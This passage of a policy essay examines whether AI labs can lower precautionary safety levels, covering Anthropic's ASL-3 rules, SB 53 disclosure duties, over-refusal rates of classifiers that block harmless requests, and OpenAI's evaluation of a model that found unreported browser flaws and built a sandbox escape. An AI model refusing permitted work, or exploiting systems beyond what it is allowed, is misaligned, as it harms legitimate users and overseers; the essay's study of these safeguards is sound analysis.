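The promise is also weaker than it looks. In a footnote to version 3.4, Anthropic says that this part of the policy only summarises commitments made elsewhere. The fuller commitment, in the rules for Risk Reports, is either to keep to the practices a report describes or to track and report noteworthy changes. Anthropic adds that it "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk.

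If Anthropic weakens a safeguard, it generally discloses the change in its next Risk Report. Reports can be six months apart and each can be up to 30 days out of date, so the public might not learn of the change for about seven months.

GovAI notes that company policies like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB 53, and National Law Review lists the duty to publish a safety framework among the law's obligations already in effect. The statute, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a large AI developer to comply with its own framework. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The section doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve the change, and it sets no standard for the justification.

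These conditions apply to changes in the framework, but Anthropic could withdraw a level from one model without changing the framework. The law also requires a new public report when a developer releases a substantially modified version of a model, though the developer's framework describes how it decides what counts as substantial. Switching off a classifier leaves the model itself unchanged, so a company could argue that no report was due.

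It is also uncertain how far the law applies to the RSP. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that it handles SB 53 compliance in separate frameworks. The duty to justify changes would then apply to those frameworks, and Anthropic could revise the RSP without triggering it. A broader provision bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, wherever they make them, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that removed protections while telling the public they were still in place would have a legal problem whether those protections were in the RSP or a compliance framework.

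### A lower level for a weaker model

In October 2025 Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 at ASL-2, after releasing its two previous models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at ASL-3. *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* says that the model posed only limited risks of helping to produce weapons. Someone who looked only at the sequence of releases might think that Anthropic had become less cautious.

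Haiku 4.5 was a new model from a smaller and cheaper class and had never been at ASL-3, so Anthropic had not withdrawn a designation. Anthropic wrote in the system card that its tests meant to rule out the need for ASL-3 were all automated, and that the model "remained well below" the thresholds. The decision not to apply ASL-3 still shows that the company doesn't automatically give every new model the level of the last one.

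Anthropic supported its finding on Haiku 4.5 by noting that the model performed about as well as Claude Sonnet 4. But Anthropic had kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 by judgement, despite middling virology scores, so the comparison supports the finding only if that judgement was sound.

Anthropic has used comparisons in the same way to set safeguards against hacking. It gave Claude Sonnet 5 cyber safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 because Sonnet 5 was much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5. Comparing models is an easy way to give weaker ones lighter protections, but it can't correct a mistaken assessment of the model used for comparison.

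### Lowering a requirement for every model at once

Anthropic can also lower protections by changing the policy itself, and it has changed a precautionary threshold before. The original policy required ASL-3 for models able to replicate themselves and survive without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", and reaching it would lead only to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original trigger to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it now believed the abilities it had first considered would not require ASL-3.

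This is close to what a withdrawal for Claude Opus 4 would have looked like. Anthropic set a cautious rule under uncertainty, later decided it was too cautious, and said so publicly. But Anthropic didn't need a test result, because it had changed its view of how dangerous an ability was, not of whether a particular model had it. The board also had to approve the change, whereas the two officers could presumably have lowered a single model's level themselves.

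Claude Opus 4 remained subject to the protections after Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, because the company kept ASL-3 as the minimum for both weapons thresholds.

### Whether the doubt became permanent

Anthropic now describes newer models in terms of the CB-1 threshold. It concluded, for example, that Claude Mythos 5 had met it. That finding does not answer the question left open in May 2025, because Mythos 5 is much more capable than Claude Opus 4, which could have been well short of the threshold.

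CB-1 is also slightly narrower than the old threshold, since it covers only chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A finding under one threshold therefore doesn't automatically apply to the other.

Anthropic made this question unimportant for Claude Opus 4 without answering it. By February 2026, it required ASL-3 for any model about as capable as Claude Opus 4 or better, so a model whose own status was unresolved became the threshold for all the others. If someone proved that Claude Opus 4 had been harmless, the threshold would be in the wrong place, and Anthropic might have to reconsider every model just above it.

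Whether a precautionary designation can be withdrawn probably matters less each year for Anthropic's strongest models. If the true threshold lies somewhat above Claude Opus 4, Anthropic overprotected its leading models only until one of them crossed it. The question still matters for smaller models. Haiku 4.5 matched Sonnet 4 about five months after Sonnet 4 came out, and if small models keep catching up at anything like that pace, they will soon be as capable as Claude Opus 4. They would then get ASL-3 because of an unresolved doubt about an older model.

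### The case against a level that only goes up

A designation that can never be lowered puts a lasting burden on people with legitimate questions. Anthropic acknowledged in May 2025 that its classifiers would block some harmless content, though it expected this to affect only a narrow range of use. Vetted organisations can get exemptions, but they need an established relationship with Anthropic, basic security and a record of following its rules. A student or a new laboratory may have none of these. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy said that protections should be proportional to the risk and should not hinder progress unnecessarily.

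The published figures on refusals don't show a large burden. In the Haiku 4.5 system card, Anthropic reports how often four models refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

| Model | Level | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | ASL-2 | 4.26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | ASL-2 | 0.02% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ASL-3 | 0.02% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | ASL-3 | 0.08% |

The oldest model refused by far the most, despite its lower safety level, so better training made much more difference here than the level did. But the test covers many subjects, including violent extremism and human trafficking. If biology made up 1% of the requests and a classifier wrongly blocked one in twenty of those, the overall refusal rate would rise by only 0.05 percentage points, even though biologists would notice the blocks every day.

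Anthropic has little financial reason to find out whether it could withdraw a precautionary safety level. Suppose the protections cost $1 million a month for a model that stays on sale for a year, and a decisive trial costs $3 million and takes eight months. If the trial clears the model, Anthropic saves the last four months' costs, or $4 million. With a 50% chance of that result, the expected saving is $2 million, which is less than the trial costs.

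A defender could reply that the burden on users is tiny compared with the harm of a pandemic. Anthropic's chief scientist made a similar argument in 2025 by comparing death tolls. Suppose the protections cost society $50 million a year and a pandemic would cost $10 trillion. The protections would be worth keeping if they reduced the yearly chance of a pandemic by at least 1 in 200,000. No trial could show that a model's contribution to the risk is smaller than that.

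That argument is strong, but it would also justify the same classifiers for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released without requiring ASL-3. If the company accepts a small remaining doubt when it first assigns a level, it needs some reason to demand near certainty before removing one.

### The case against a level that is easy to lift

The best reason to make withdrawing a designation harder than assigning it is the risk of theft. If Anthropic relaxed security and somebody copied the model's weights, it could not get them back, and the thief could remove the model's refusals. Switching off the classifiers by mistake would be easier to correct, because Anthropic could switch them on again the same day. A sensible procedure would therefore set a higher bar for lowering security than for loosening the classifiers.

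Commercial pressure also favors withdrawing a designation. Customers complain when their questions are blocked, but people don't know when a safeguard has protected them. A long period without an attack could equally mean that the safeguards work or that they are unnecessary, but it might be taken as evidence for withdrawal. And the officers who would approve a withdrawal work for the company that would save money from it.

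Mowshowitz calls for a much higher bar before a company relaxes a safety rule, and this applies to withdrawing a precautionary level too. If a company could drop the level after one encouraging result, the level would give the public little protection, because a company that runs enough small tests will eventually get such a result by chance.

Many engineers solve a similar problem with two settings. A thermostat that turned the heating on and off at exactly 20 degrees would switch constantly, so it might turn the heating on at 19 and off at 21. Anthropic could likewise apply ASL-3 when it can't rule a threshold out, and remove it only after a large trial and an outside review. Users would still have a way to get the level lifted, but it would be slow.

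Anthropic is more likely to adjust a model's protections than to withdraw its designation. It can narrow what the classifiers block, or exempt more users, without changing the safety level. These changes help legitimate users sooner than a formal withdrawal would, but they are harder for outsiders to notice, and many small adjustments could leave a model with much weaker protections at the same level.

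### How OpenAI resolved a similar doubt

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. "Critical" is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Anthropic's RSP. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal.

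OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent for risky actions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

The doubt lasted 25 days, until OpenAI announced on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that further testing had shown that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws, but it might have seen those flaws during training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only that summer in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. While taking the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

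Experts then tried the model on a well-defended browser and operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to full control.

OpenAI still had to use some judgement because the threshold refers to "many" systems and the company described only a few. But its evidence was far more direct than anything Anthropic had for biology, because researchers can see whether an attack works on a test computer without hurting anyone, which they can't do with a biological weapon.

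OpenAI also had a more pressing reason to find an answer, because its doubt was delaying a product and it needed to know which safeguards the product required. Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4 with protections it judged sufficient either way, so it could sell the model without ever settling the question.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls it OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level and describes stronger safeguards for the company's staff and customers. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work.

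Those safeguards also burden legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might mistakenly stop harmless tasks, including some unrelated to security. Users of OpenAI's own apps may be able to review the action and continue, but for developers using the API, the task ends. OpenAI said it would keep adjusting the safeguards to reduce these interruptions.

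OpenAI never had to decide whether to lift its precautions for Astra, because the tests confirmed the danger. If they had not, OpenAI would have faced the choice that Anthropic left open for Claude Opus 4, but customers would still have been waiting for the model, and there would have been much clearer evidence that relaxing the precautions was safe.
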